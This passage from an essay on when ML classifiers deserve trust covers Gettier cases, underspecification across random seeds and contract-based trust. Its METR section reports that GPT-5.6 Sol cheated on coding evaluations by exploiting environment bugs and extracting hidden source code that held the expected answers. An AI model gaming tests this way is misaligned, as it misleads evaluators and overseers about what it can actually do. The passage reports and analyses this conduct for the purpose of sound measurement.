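The standard example of being right by luck comes from *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963). Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but it isn't knowledge.

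Suppose a user has seen the classifier's test score and assumes that the classifier recognises opinions. It then labels as positive a review that says only that *Titanic* had the writer in tears. The label is correct, but the user's belief in it rests on a reasonable assumption that is false, as Smith's belief did.

Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge requires sensitivity, meaning that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. Smith fails this condition because he would have believed the same thing if his own pocket had been empty. A user who relies on the naive Bayes classifier fails it too. The classifier correctly labels "Titanic was wonderful" as positive, but it would have given "Titanic was dull" the same label. A counterfactual edit is therefore a practical test of sensitivity.

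The comparison with Gettier has limits. Smith was right through a single coincidence that would not help him predict who gets the next job, whereas the title usually gives the right label as long as the reviews come from the same source, which is closer to a limited skill than to luck. The classifier also has no beliefs, so the comparison applies only to the person who accepts its labels. A user who knew about the title and its nine-to-one odds would be making an informed bet, with no false assumption. Someone who applied the classifier to new reviews without knowing about the title would be right by luck if the correlation happened to hold there.

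*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies Gettier's idea to AI systems that act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly, and describes their success as lucky. It draws on the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between success through competence and success by luck. But a bad explanation alone doesn't show that the success was lucky, because a system may have a sound procedure and describe it badly. Showing that it was lucky would require evidence that the procedure fails when circumstances change slightly.

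### One hundred models with the same score

In the made-up test, the classifier with the shortcut scored half a point higher on held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied cases in which both kinds of model score the same. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may behave differently elsewhere, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets.

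One such detail is the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. The researchers trained BERT from the beginning with five different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had an accuracy between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent.

The researchers then tested the models on sentences in which "he" or "she" could refer to either of two people, one of them described by profession. The rest of the sentence made clear which person was meant, so the pronoun's gender should not have mattered. They measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the probability each model gave to the person with the profession, and correlated these changes with the percentage of women in that profession in the United States. A model that had not learned the link between gender and jobs should have a correlation near zero. The correlations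 of the 100 models ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

Test accuracy barely predicted where in this range a model would fall. Its rank correlation with the gender measure was 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gender measure is limited because it records how closely a model's changes follow the employment figures, not how large the changes are, but it distinguishes models that test accuracy can't.

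Distribution shift had a similar effect on images. Fifty classifiers that differed only in their random seed averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

These results suggest that a serious shortcut may not show up in the test score. They also suggest that a developer may be able to avoid one without losing accuracy, by training several models and choosing among them with an additional test. But D'Amour and colleagues warn that the result of such a test applies only to the model tested, so a developer who retrains with a new seed has to run it again.

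### Trust for a stated purpose

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) argues that it makes no sense to ask whether a model deserves trust without saying what for. The paper calls this purpose a contract. A person trusts a model if they believe it can keep the contract and they accept the risk that it won't.

Trust is warranted, on this account, if the model's ability to keep the contract is what causes it. One can test this by secretly making the model worse and measuring whether people trust it less. Trust inspired by a polished interface would stay the same, so it is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good. (The study of huskies and wolves couldn't make this comparison, because it included only a bad classifier.)

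A user's trust in a model can be warranted because they understand the model's real reasoning and find it acceptable, or because the model has passed a good test. Jacovi and colleagues define a good test as one that a model can pass only if it can keep the contract, meaning the behavior the user is trusting it to maintain. Held-out accuracy can therefore be a good test for some contracts but not others.

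Suppose a library wants to use a classifier to sort an archive of old film reviews, which come from the same source as the training data, and needs at least 80 per cent of the labels to be correct. Someone reads 400 reviews drawn at random from the archive and finds that the classifier labelled 342 (85.5 per cent) correctly. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the classifier very probably meets the requirement. The librarians are justified in trusting it because a worse classifier would have done worse on the sample. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the classifier uses titles. But the same test would not justify using the labels to find hostile reviews of *Titanic*, since the classifier marks all of them as positive.

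A studio that wants to follow opinion of its new *Titanic* needs something else, namely an estimate that rises and falls with the share of favourable reviews. The classifier with the shortcut reports that 100 per cent are favourable whatever the critics write. The classifier that ignores titles labels 85 per cent of both favourable and hostile reviews correctly, so if s is the true share of favourable reviews, it reports

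reported share = 0.85 × s + 0.15 × (1 − s) = 0.15 + 0.7 × s

The classifier reports 78 per cent favourable reviews when the true share is 90, and 22 per cent when the true share is 10. Both figures are wrong, but the studio can correct them by subtracting 0.15 and dividing by 0.7, as long as the error rates stay the same for the new film. Before trusting the classifier for this purpose, the studio needs to know its accuracy on favourable and hostile reviews separately, and to check that swapping titles doesn't change the labels. Once reviews of the new film appear, the studio should also have someone read a sample of them.

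The contract is different again when a company scores texts that name people or groups, such as comments about employees, because the score should not depend on the name. Overall accuracy is nearly useless as evidence of this, since the small, consistent differences that Kiritchenko and Mohammad found between names would rarely change a label. Jacovi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's performance on large collections of people of different races, but a classifier can be equally accurate for two groups and still favour one. Suppose that half the texts about each group are favourable and the classifier labels 85 per cent correctly for both. If all its errors mark favourable texts as unfavourable for one group and do the reverse for the other, it labels 35 per cent of texts about the first group favourable and 65 per cent of texts about the second. Swapping names in the same text would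 reveal this bias.

For this last use, even a very low error rate may not be good enough. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that egregious errors should count against an algorithm's reliability however rare they are. Durán (2025) disputes this view in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) hold in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that one can't assess reliability without considering the people involved and the ethical stakes. One badly mistaken score in a thousand hardly affects a studio's average, but it matters a great deal to an employee who loses a promotion because of it.

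### When cheating changes the result

A sentiment test accepts a correct label however the model arrived at it. METR's test of programming ability also takes into account how the model got its result. METR uses the test to estimate a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

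In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, based on the same attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task doesn't allow. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

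METR usually counts cheating as failure. This makes sense if the time horizon is supposed to predict how a model will do on real work, where there is no hidden answer to extract. But the resulting 11.3 hours is an imperfect measure of ability. It is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and too high if METR missed any cheating. Leaving out the cheating left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so that approach isn't neutral either. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

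A sentiment classifier that relies on the title may still produce a correct and useful label, but a program that passes hidden tests because the model saw the answers may not work on anything else. In both cases, the number of successes means little until someone decides which ways of succeeding should count. METR could apply its rule only because it examined how the model had succeeded.

### What accuracy can and cannot settle

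London and Krishnan are right about cases like the library's archive, where someone can draw a random sample from the very texts that the model will label. Accuracy on that sample is the best evidence for trusting the model, and an explanation of the model adds little. People who insist on an explanation may end up with a worse classifier.

The studio can't draw such a sample before the film comes out. Past accuracy is evidence about future reviews only if whatever made the classifier right before will still be there. To judge whether it will, the studio has to know what the classifier relies on. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly treats opacity in medicine as a problem insofar as it may prevent a model from working in new settings or doctors from making good decisions with it.

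Behavioural tests, such as swapping a title or a name, can give evidence about how a model reaches its answers without explaining the process in words. A reliabilist can accept such a test as a measure of accuracy on well-chosen cases. Much of the dispute about accuracy and explanation is therefore about which cases to test. Explanation tools are still useful because they can suggest cases that nobody had thought of. A list of tests always leaves something out, and the 100 pronoun models would have looked interchangeable to anyone who hadn't thought to test for gender.

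Good reasons also don't justify trust in a model if its answers are often wrong. The two graduate students' word lists from 2002 contained only words that anyone would accept as reasons to call a review positive or negative, yet they mislabelled more than a third of the reviews.
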